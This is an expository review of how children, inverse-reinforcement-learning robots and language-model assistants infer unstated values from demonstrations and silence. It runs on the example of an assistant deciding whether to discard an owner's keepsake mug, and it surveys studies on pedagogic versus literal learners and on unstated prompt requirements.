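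An earlier study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2010) varied whether the adult gave signs of teaching. Children inferred a norm even when the adult gave no such signs and used no phrases such as "this is the way it goes". According to *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, the only cue they used was whether the adult behaved as though the action was familiar. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) suggest that teaching may still lead children to rely more heavily on what they infer.

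An assistant could therefore infer a value its owner doesn't hold even if it doesn't assume she is teaching. It might see her wipe the counter with a blue cloth, conclude that people should use that cloth for counters, and object when her husband picks up a green one.

The children may not have inferred a norm, though. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* gives a simpler explanation, in which the puppet's different action surprises the child, who then expects to miss out on approval or a warm feeling and protests to get the familiar action back. By this age, some children have learned that words like "No!" and "must" change what other people do, so they can use these words without having a rule in mind. Seeing one person do something once is also poor evidence that a whole group expects it. Researchers could test this explanation by making both of the puppet's actions equally familiar and checking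 whether children still protest.

### Whether silence really permits

Experiments on closure principles show what people infer, and those inferences can be mistaken. Many liberal philosophers hold that people are free to act as they like unless someone can justify interfering. Gaus and Nichols defend a system of rules based on natural liberty because open societies keep producing situations that nobody foresaw, and people can explore these without waiting for permission if they may try whatever isn't forbidden. They also discuss critics such as the philosopher Rainer Forst, who seems to worry that the natural liberty principle exempts liberty from the need for justification that applies to equality and justice.

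Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, argue that Gaus's defence of the presumption fails. The defence relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Stanley Benn. In their view, the thought experiment shows at best that the presumption will favour liberty if liberty is the only concern anyone has specified as relevant, and the same would hold for any other concern. They also deny that Gaus and Nichols's experiments show that people's intuitions about this are fairly uniform. The results give this second objection some support, since people taught permissions came to the opposite conclusion about the same green barn.

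The assistant can leave most of this dispute to philosophers. A presumption of liberty concerns what people may do with their own lives, and the mug belongs to the owner. Even if she has no right to an explanation of everything her neighbours do, she can reasonably expect the assistant to ask before getting rid of her things.

A learner could reproduce people's inferences perfectly and still learn bad rules. May notes that in Nichols's account the evidence consists mainly of what parents or society treat as violations, which isn't always a good guide to ethics. He doubts that this kind of learning explains why Americans' attitudes towards gay people changed so quickly and across age groups. He thinks a larger factor was that people came to see it as inconsistent to respect a gay child or friend but reject other gay people.

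*Learning social rules* recommends asking what purpose a rule serves. On this view, a law has a loophole when its wording fails to serve its purpose, and people who know the purpose can fix the wording. If the owner explains that the blue jug must stay because her aunt made it, the assistant has a reason to ask who the mug belonged to, which neither closure principle would prompt it to do.

### A list of things to keep

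Suppose the owner gives the assistant a list of things it must never throw away, and the mug isn't on it. By natural liberty, the mug can go. Whether that is a safe conclusion depends on how much of what she cares about reaches the list. Let c be the chance that she would have listed the mug if she treasured it, and suppose the assistant began with a belief of 1/2 that she did. By Bayes' rule, its belief after reading the list should be

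(1 − c) ÷ (2 − c)

If the owner lists everything she treasures, c is 1 and the belief falls to zero. The business students came up with only 44% of the objectives they later ticked. If the owner likewise lists only 44% of what she treasures, the belief falls only to 0.36. With the same penalties as before, throwing the mug away then has an expected penalty of 3.6, compared with 2 for asking, so the assistant should ask. It can stop asking about such things only if c is above 0.75.

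The owner may well do better than the students, especially if she walks round the kitchen while writing the list. The assistant also doesn't have to ask about everything she left out. For example, it can throw away an empty jam jar, because it had little reason to think she wanted the jar in the first place.

She could instead have written a list of things the assistant may throw away, such as food scraps, packaging and old newspapers. People who read that list would tend to leave the mug alone, and probably a burnt-out light bulb too. Her values would be the same either way, and she might have chosen between the lists without thinking. An assistant that knew this would give less weight to the form of the list and still ask about the mug.

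## Machines that learn goals from demonstrations

If the owner doesn't write a list, a machine has to work out her values from her behaviour. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for the reward function that best explains what a person did. It needs a *human model*, which gives the probability of each action for every reward function the person might have. Most human models assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that people usually choose what serves them best but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how well the action serves the person in the long run and β is how reliably she picks the best one. When β is zero she acts at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

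In this model, a person pursues her own goals, so a robot that uses it is a literal learner. Designers can make the robot a pedagogic learner by giving it a model of a teacher instead.

### A person and a robot with one goal

The case for having a machine assume it is being taught starts with the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function. Only the person knows that function at the start, but both know which functions are possible and how likely each one is. If the person wants coffee, a robot that simply adopted her reward function might try to get coffee for itself, but in the assistance game it does well only if she gets coffee.

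The rules don't require the person to teach, but she has a reason to, because a robot that knows what she wants will earn more reward for them both. Brewing a quick cup while the robot watches teaches it little, so she would do better to show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game in which a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes her choice literally concludes that she prefers staples, though it can't tell by how much, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally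 and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

This sacrifice is worthwhile whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So even when a robot expects an expert who is just doing the task, a person can sometimes teach it better by acting differently.

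The example shows why the person should teach, but not why the robot should assume that she is teaching. All of the gain comes from her behaviour, because a robot that knew about her sacrifice would infer that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55 and would still make 50 of each.

In the researchers' simulations, a robot learned which parts of a map were valuable by watching a simulated person steer it. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A simulated teacher also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned better from the teacher on every measure, even though it was a literal learner in both cases.

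### A robot that expects teaching

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, studied what happens when the robot also expects to be taught. In a simulated kitchen, a person wants to make soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which does. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes she is acting as though it already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer her goal. A pedagogic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, so she must want soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, but only the pedagogic robot helps her finish the meal.

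The researchers then ran games with four possible recipes and varied how reliably the simulated person chose her best action.

| How reliably the person acts (β) | Literal pair cooks the right meal | Pedagogic pair cooks the right meal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

A pedagogic pair can therefore do more than twice as well as a literal one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster way to solve assistance games and applied it to larger ones. In those solutions, too, the person taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up better off.

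However, the table compares only a simulated teacher whose robot expects teaching with a simulated non-teacher whose robot doesn't, so it can't show what happens when the robot is wrong about the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players with an agreed strategy "clearly infeasible in reality". Fisac and colleagues point out that assistance games can also have more than one workable convention, so two players who both expect teaching could still misunderstand each other, just as the owner and the assistant could.

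### How people act when they are showing

People act differently when they teach. In the first of two experiments by Ho and colleagues, 59 people moved a marker across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. Often two routes were equally short, but one made the destination clear earlier. People showing the goal to a partner chose the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

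The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or dangerous. Stepping on a dangerous tile lost two points, and reaching the goal earned ten. The players knew which colours were safe, and half of them also knew that a partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. The players who knew about the partner crossed a greater variety of safe colours. They also looped back more, revisiting 1.38 tiles on average compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard literal algorithm learned the reward function better from their demonstrations than from the other players' moves, even though it did not account for teaching.

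Detours in this game carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The owner of a kitchen loses time on detours, so she may show less than these players did.

### Which mistake costs more

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan therefore ask whether the robot does more damage by treating a person as a teacher when she isn't one or by failing to notice that she is.

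Their example of the grass and the pavement makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 1/2 that walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. When a literal robot sees her on the pavement once, its belief that the grass is allowed becomes

(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

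A pedagogic robot is sure that she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so its belief falls to 0.

To compare the mistakes, suppose that the penalty is 2 for asking, as in the kitchen, and 10 for acting on the wrong rule. The literal robot believes there is a 1/3 chance that the grass is fine to walk on, so keeping off has an expected penalty of 3.33, and the robot asks instead. The pedagogic robot sees no risk in keeping off, so it does so without asking. If either robot sees the person on the grass, it knows that the grass is fine.

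| Person | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 1 |
| Not teaching | Literal | 1.5 |
| Not teaching | Pedagogic | 2.5 |

The literal robot's mistake is to ask a teacher an unnecessary question. The pedagogic robot makes the worse mistake of following a rule that doesn't exist. It does this in the quarter of cases where the grass is allowed but a person who isn't teaching happens to take the pavement.

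Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff a pair receives. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality follows from how the players are defined:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best possible partner for a pedagogic person.
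- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic person is by definition at least as good a partner for a literal robot as a literal person is.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is by definition the best possible partner for a literal person.

The proof holds even if the person is an imperfect teacher, as long as she does no worse by teaching than she would by ignoring the robot.

The inequalities allow ties. In the office-supplies game, the two robots act the same way whatever the person does, so it makes no difference which one she has. The proof shows only that a pedagogic robot with a literal person can never do better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person, although Milli and Dragan write that it will "always do worse."

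The ranking also isn't enough to decide which robot to build, because that depends on how many people teach. With the penalties above, a literal robot has a lower average penalty if fewer than half of the people it meets are teaching, and a pedagogic robot does if more than half are.

### The test on real demonstrations

The theorem assumes that each robot has an accurate model of the human. To see what happens when the model is inaccurate, Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the experiment with coloured tiles, which had 60 participants. Each of three colours could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. A robot started by giving each function a probability of 1/8, watched a demonstration, updated the probabilities and picked the most probable function. Its answer counted as correct only if it was right about all three colours.

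The human models came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). The literal robot modeled the person as noisily rational, while the pedagogic robot modeled someone who tried to earn points in the game and also valued every step that raised a literal robot's belief in the true reward function.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot should do at least as well as the literal robot with people who were teaching, but it was slightly less accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant. So the test doesn't establish that a literal robot is better for teachers, but the pedagogic robot's expected advantage did not appear.

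Many of the pedagogic robot's errors were probably like its mistake about the grass. A player in a hurry might cross only orange tiles because they lie on her way to the goal. A robot that expects her to step on every safe colour would conclude that purple is dangerous.

The error arose because the teaching model did not describe the participants accurately. When Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated people who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one, as expected.

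### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people they had classed as teachers were just playing. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the people asked only to play better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those also asked to teach. The researchers then simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just played. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

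People might also switch between teaching and playing from one step to the next. A model in which people taught on half the steps fitted the would-be teachers much better than one in which they always or never taught. Even models with teaching on 1% or 99% of steps fitted far better than those with none or only teaching. The best proportion varied widely between individuals, and when the simulated people varied in the same way, the pedagogic robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

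This explains only part of the result. A pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot, so the real participants must have departed from the teaching model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides further evidence that people are not ideal teachers. In the study, people used rewards and punishments to train simulated dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles. An ideal teacher who could see how a dog learned would need 11 steps on average, however quickly the dog learned and however much it cared about later rewards. People taught fairly efficiently when the dog learned quickly from each reward and cared little about later ones, but even then they fell short of the ideal. They were teaching by feedback rather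 than demonstration, but a robot that expects an ideal teacher is likely to be wrong in either case.

### When a better prediction gives a worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate human model, the one that mixes teaching with playing. This model predicted people's moves much better, but it did not improve the robot's guesses about their reward functions.

They explain how this can happen with an abstract example, which also works with mugs. Suppose nine owners each have an old mug, and two models differ on how owners who treasure their mugs behave.

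| What the owner does | If she doesn't treasure it (both models) | If she treasures it (model 1) | If she treasures it (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps paintbrushes in it | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lifts it down with both hands | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Three of the owners don't treasure their mugs. Two of those owners keep paintbrushes in their mugs, and one leaves hers alone. The other six owners treasure their mugs. Four of them lift their mugs down with both hands, and two leave theirs alone.

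Model 1 predicts this behaviour better. It gives the nine actions a combined probability of 64/19,683, compared with 16/19,683 for model 2. But both models are certain, and right, about the owners who use paintbrushes or both hands. They differ only on the three who leave their mugs alone. If a robot starts with a belief of 1/2 that an owner treasures her mug, model 1 keeps it at 1/2 for each of the three, so the probability it gives to the truth about all three is 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 raises the belief to 2/3, which is right for two of them and wrong for one. The probability it gives to the truth is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result, but 4/27 is correct.)

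The example depends on a faulty prior. Model 1 matches the owners' behaviour exactly, but it scores lower because the robot started with a probability of 1/2 that an owner treasures the mug, when two-thirds of these owners do. Model 2's error about behaviour happens to compensate for this. If the robot had started at 2/3, model 1 would have scored 4/27, or about 0.148, and model 2 only 16/125, or 0.128. A faulty prior can't explain the failure with the tiles, because every participant played each of the eight reward functions once, so a prior of 1/8 was correct.

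Even when the prior is right, a model that predicts a person's behavior better can also be worse at inferring her values. Suppose the owner hums nine-tenths of the time, regardless of what she values. A model that expects her to hum only a tenth of the time predicts her badly, but this error doesn't affect what it infers about her values, because humming is equally likely under every hypothesis about them. Another model might be right about the humming but slightly wrong about how she handles the mug, and so predict her better overall but misjudge what she values. A robot's designers therefore can't tell whether a model of human behavior is good enough by checking only how well it predicts people.

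### Human observers of the same demonstrations

People seem to cope better with the teaching assumption than this robot did. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed new participants the 464 demonstrations from the tile experiment, one each, and asked which colours were safe. Some read that the demonstrator was trying to communicate to them which colours were safe, whether or not that was true.

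The demonstrations affected observers' accuracy more than the instructions did. Watching someone who really was teaching raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5, while being told that the person was communicating raised them by a factor of 1.14. The researchers found no sign that this instruction helped less when the person had only been playing, as it should have if the observers had reasoned like the pedagogic robot. The instruction also raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

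In the same study, literal and pedagogic computer observers showed a similar pattern when run on these demonstrations. This partly conflicts with Milli and Dragan's result, possibly because the study scored each colour separately, whereas their robots had to be right about all three. The model settings may matter too. Milli and Dragan took theirs from the 2018 paper, where they were chosen because they produced humanlike paths, not because they led to good inferences. Milli and Dragan's test is therefore good evidence that the teaching assumption can fail with real teachers, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

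### Other errors in human models

A robot's model of a person can be wrong in other ways besides mistaking play for teaching. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the model has to be. They first show that, for any task with a continuous range of actions, they can construct a person who differs from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount but still leads the robot to a badly wrong reward function. The construction changes her behaviour only at the exact actions the robot happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

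Their second, more hopeful answer is that under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward function is at most 2/c times the error in the human model, where the constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition rules out people who prefer chocolate to vanilla and then switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the robot's model of the player changed from near-perfect to more like these real players, its error about the reward fell steadily.

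None of the errors they studied involved teaching, but their measure of model error shows why the two mistakes about the grass are so unequal. It is the logarithm of the ratio between each action's actual probability and the probability the model gives it, averaged over what the person does. If the grass is allowed, a teacher always walks on it, while a literal robot gives this a probability of one half, so the error is log 2, or about 0.69. A person who isn't teaching takes the pavement half the time, but a pedagogic robot gives this a probability of zero, so the error is infinite. The theorem concerns reward functions that vary continuously, so it doesn't strictly cover this example, but even if it did, a limit proportional to an infinite error would guarantee nothing.

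A robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a pedagogic assistant assumes that an owner weighed showing the mug against leaving it out, even when she had forgotten about it.

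In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that the harm depended on how the robot's list of options differed from the person's. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. When the robot imagined extra options but the person still had the best one available, the robot gained slightly on average (0.04). When the best option was one that only the robot had imagined, as with the forgotten mug, it lost 0.23. The average loss rose to 2.06 when the person also had options that the robot didn't know about. The option the person chose could then be the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

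They suggest that robots unsure of a person's options should assume too many rather than too few. But their simulated people weren't teaching, and this advice could backfire with a pedagogic assistant. If it overestimates how many ways the owner had to draw attention to the mug, it will infer too much from her silence.

### Recent work on wrong human models

Researchers have since tried to reduce robots' dependence on a single model of human behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls inference from behaviour "highly brittle" when the model is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, and using it to train a system to infer the reward directly from behaviour. Such a system could in principle learn from past owners how often people didn't mention a mug because they didn't care about it. It would need examples from people who had forgotten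 to mention things, and a record of what they had forgotten.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes. If a slightly different reward function would explain the person's behaviour, then what the robot learns works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The guarantee covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and someone who acts more or less randomly than the robot expects. But an owner who has forgotten the mug behaves as if she doesn't care about it, and a robot that matched her performance would look after the mug no better than she would while she had forgotten it.

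*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this confusion. Its example is a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to pay attention to it.

In one model, each feature of the task has a weight θᵢ, which is how much the demonstrator cares about it, and an attention level βᵢ. The demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the product of the two. If the product is near zero, either low weight or low attention could be the reason, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't reveal which. The usual methods assume equal attention to every feature, so they treat a near-zero product as evidence that the demonstrator doesn't care about the feature.

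Merker and colleagues have the robot look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. This would work for the laptop but might not for the mug. The owner never touches the mug while she cleans, so its position doesn't vary whether she treasures it or not.

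### Values missing from the robot's list

In Milli and Dragan's test, the true reward function was always one of the robot's eight hypotheses. Their results therefore measure how often a robot picks the wrong values from a list that contains the right ones, not whether it can discover a value missing from the list. Fisac and colleagues' robot likewise had all four recipes, and Merker and colleagues assume the robot starts with a set of features that might matter. A language model can help draw up that set, but the robot will ask about the mug only if the set includes it.

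The instructions in the tile experiment also told people which colours were safe before they moved, whereas the owner of the kitchen has to rely on memory. Some people still left out a safe colour they had just read about.

If the players had also cared about a fourth colour that neither robot had a hypothesis about, the literal robot's advantage would not have helped. Like the assistant that had never considered the mug, both robots would have seen no reason to ask and would have walked across that colour. Noticing that none of a robot's hypotheses fits the person's behaviour is a separate problem.

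## Language-model assistants and wishes left unstated

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies use such models to build assistants like ChatGPT. Unlike the robots in the tile game, a language model isn't given a list of eight reward functions to choose from, and it has processed many stories about keepsakes and grandmothers, so it could come up with the idea that a cracked mug matters to someone. Nobody writes a human model for it, so researchers must test whether it treats a person as a teacher.

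### Do models narrow their guesses?

A learner that makes the teaching assumption should at least notice when a set of examples is narrower than it had to be. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models on this with the number game, asking whether a program that had produced a few numbers would also produce another. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and all end in 3. If the two rules start out equally likely, the size principle favours "ends in 3" by 625 to 1. They compared the models' answers with those of 606 people. They also tested the models on cities, where Austin, Dallas and Houston could be examples of Texan cities or of American ones.

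When the prompt contained only the question, the models showed little preference for the narrowest rule. Llama-3-8B answered yes for 85% of the numbers, while people did so for 24%. GPT-4o did slightly better than the other models once it had three or four examples. It could already identify the numbers' properties, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on separate questions such as whether 2 is even. When the researchers added each number's properties to the prompt, noting for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's. Having it reason step by step, after two worked examples, had a similar effect. The weaker models improved less consistently.

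So GPT-4o could make the inference but mostly didn't until the prompt drew attention to the competing rules, after which it excluded more numbers. This could complicate an obvious remedy for the mug, which is for a developer to give the assistant a checklist of things that owners often care about, such as keepsakes. The checklist would give the assistant a hypothesis about the mug that it might otherwise lack, but it would also let the assistant conclude, from the owner's failure to mention any keepsakes, that she has none.

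The experiment doesn't test the teaching assumption. A computer program isn't trying to help anyone, and a learner only has to assume strong sampling to prefer "ends in 3".

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares people and models on psychology experiments, includes newer ones. In one example, a program produced 15, 39 and 35, and only 2 of 11 people thought it was likely to produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered ten times each and said yes every time, giving the reason that all the numbers were odd. People seem to have been unsure whether the rule was "odd numbers" or something like "numbers in the teens and thirties".

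"Odd" is the only one of the 33 rules used by Padmanabhan and colleagues that fits all three numbers, so the newer models' mistake was failing to allow for a rule that wasn't on the list. An assistant that settled on "she likes clean surfaces" in the same way could throw away the mug without having reasoned about the owner's silence. The researchers chose this example because people and models disagreed about it, so it doesn't show how often they disagree. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure that by fitting the same Bayesian model to people and models and comparing how strongly each leans towards rules or similarity.

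The same question comes up whenever a user puts examples in a prompt. Suppose the owner wants help with thank-you notes and pastes in three old ones, all to relatives and all mentioning the weather. An assistant that narrows too much will mention the weather in a note to her dentist, while one that narrows too little will miss the warmth she wanted it to copy. The older models in the number game tended to narrow too little, but that result may not carry over to letters, which have many more properties than numbers.

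### Advice, accidents and motives

A pedagogic learner also has to distinguish what someone chose to tell it from what it found out by other means. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-player game in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* Each player estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player's pictures were harder but had the same answers. After making a first guess, the second player saw a number from the first player and could revise the guess. In some games the first player gave the number as advice, while in others the second player got it by spying on the first player's own answer.

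GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates less after advice than after spying. People moved less after advice too, though the difference was small (34% of the way towards the other player's number, compared with 37% after spying). The models also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it, and this affected the models more than it affected people.

How far these models trusted a number therefore depended on whether someone meant to inform them. An adviser may gain by misleading, but a player who doesn't know that anyone is spying has no reason to. A learner who assumes it is being taught also considers what a trusted person would have said if something else were true. This game can't test that further step, because the adviser gave one number for each picture and had nothing to leave out.

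Even the sensitivity to motives weakened in a more realistic setting. Wu and colleagues asked models to judge products recommended by people who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. In these simple scenarios, the judgments of models that answered without extended reasoning correlated with people's at more than 0.9. For 300 sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, the models' judgments correlated with those of a rational listener at below 0.2, partly because other details in the adverts distracted the models. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgments much closer to the rational listener's.

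GPT-4o likewise used its knowledge of numbers only after a prompt referred to it. An assistant in a real kitchen gets many irrelevant details and no such prompt. It may not consider whether the owner is teaching, in which case its conclusion about the mug will depend on its default behavior.

Models may also overestimate how good people's motives are. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares how people, Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models rate other people's motives, and its title states the result. A learner that overestimates how helpful people are will more readily believe that they are teaching it. However, helpfulness is only one of the conditions for trusting a teacher's silence, because a kind owner can still forget about her mug.

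A learner that expects people to act too sensibly will overlook the possibility that they forgot something. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models predict people's decisions in 9,831 choices between two gambles. The rational choice is the gamble with the higher average payout. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational choice, but people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

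People, too, mistakenly assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues also gave models 47 descriptions of what someone had chosen and asked what that person preferred. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers, and both fitted the assumption that the chooser was rational. A model can therefore seem to understand people well because it agrees with them about what others want, even when both are wrong in the same way.

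An assistant can expect people to be rational without expecting them to teach. A perfectly rational owner who is only cleaning has no reason to mention the mug. But if the assistant thinks she is teaching and also expects her to be rational, it will treat her silence as more informative than it is, because it won't allow for her having forgotten the mug.

### Models as teachers and as pupils

The best evidence that language models can reason about what someone failed to do comes from an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), where the models were the teachers. A learner moves down a network of circles and collects the points in each one. The learner knows only some of the links between circles and takes the best route it knows. The model sees the whole network and the learner's route, then reveals one link that should help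 the learner do better next time.

A good teacher infers that a learner who didn't take a link to a circle worth more points probably doesn't know about the link. A lazier teacher directs the learner to wherever the points are highest. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked through 40 of these problems, and the careful strategy best explained what most of the models did. People were more divided between the two strategies.

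The careful strategy treats something the learner didn't do as evidence of what the learner doesn't know. An assistant could reason the same way about an owner who didn't show it the mug. These models can apparently make the inference about learners, which makes it more plausible that they make the one about owners but doesn't show that they do. The instructions also told the models that the learner had taken the best route it knew, whereas nobody can promise the assistant that the owner has shown everything she values. Harootonian and colleagues add that a model could have learned shortcuts that pick the same links without representing what the learner knows.

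In another experiment, models were taught by a teacher who was wrong. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used results from 100 children aged seven to ten, who had five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. In a video, a teacher opened the red box with a red key and said that each key opens the box of the same colour. In fact, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, and the red key worked only because it also had the right number. Some shapes were out of sight, so a child had to pick up a box to count them. Two-thirds of the children opened all five boxes, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes.

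The researchers built agents that used a language model to write possible rules as short computer programs, test them and revise them. These agents always tried the teacher's colour rule first, whereas 21 of the 100 children began with a key that didn't match the colour of the box. But after a few keys had failed, the agents inspected the boxes more systematically than the children, 30 of whom never examined a box at all.

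The agents trusted the lesson at first and then gathered more evidence than most of the children. They had more reason than the children to follow the lesson, because the prompt presented the teacher's rule as the starting point. The researchers warn against treating the agents as a model of how children think. An agent could also keep using the taught rule after finding evidence against it. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.2 ended with a program that matched numbers for the boxes it had inspected but went back to matching colours for the rest.

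When a box stays locked, the agent can tell that the lesson was wrong. An assistant that puts the mug in the kitchen bin gets no such sign. If it looks further only after something fails, nothing will prompt it to do so until the owner notices that the mug is missing.

Qin and colleagues also noticed that the agents considered only simple rules about colour, shape and number, and never proposed a plausible but odd one, such as a rule that changes after ten attempts. This made the agents efficient, since the true rule was also simple. But a family's reason for keeping a cracked mug may be more like the odd rules, because it depends on that family's history and nothing about the mug suggests it.

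### What people leave out of prompts

People who write instructions for language models leave much unstated, partly because they expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models do this. The researchers collected 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and left out the other ten, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

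A model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if its answers met it at least 98% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini did so in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for *conditional requirements*, which apply only in some situations. One conditional requirement was to warn travellers about the weather.

The owner's wish about the mug is a conditional requirement. It has no effect on most mornings and matters only when the assistant picks up something old and damaged. It is also personal, whereas Yang and colleagues deliberately chose requirements that many people would share, and counted one as important only if three people agreed. If models reliably guess only 22.9% of shared conditional requirements, they will probably guess a smaller share of personal ones.

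Even if an assistant guesses an unstated wish correctly, it may stop doing so after an update. When the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version it replaced. Across the updates in the study, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The assistant could therefore spare the owner's keepsakes for months, and she could still lose one after a software update.

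These models are no longer current. Results on the February 2026 scenarios with unstated requirements suggest that newer models still have the problem, although the two studies score it differently.

The people who write the prompts may not discover what they left out. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many answers someone has to inspect to have a probability p of seeing an unstated requirement go unmet at least once:

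N = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − r × v × s)

Here r is how often the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it when it applies, and s is how often the person spots the violation. If a requirement applies to a fifth of answers and the model violates it in half of those, even a person who never overlooks a violation must inspect 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

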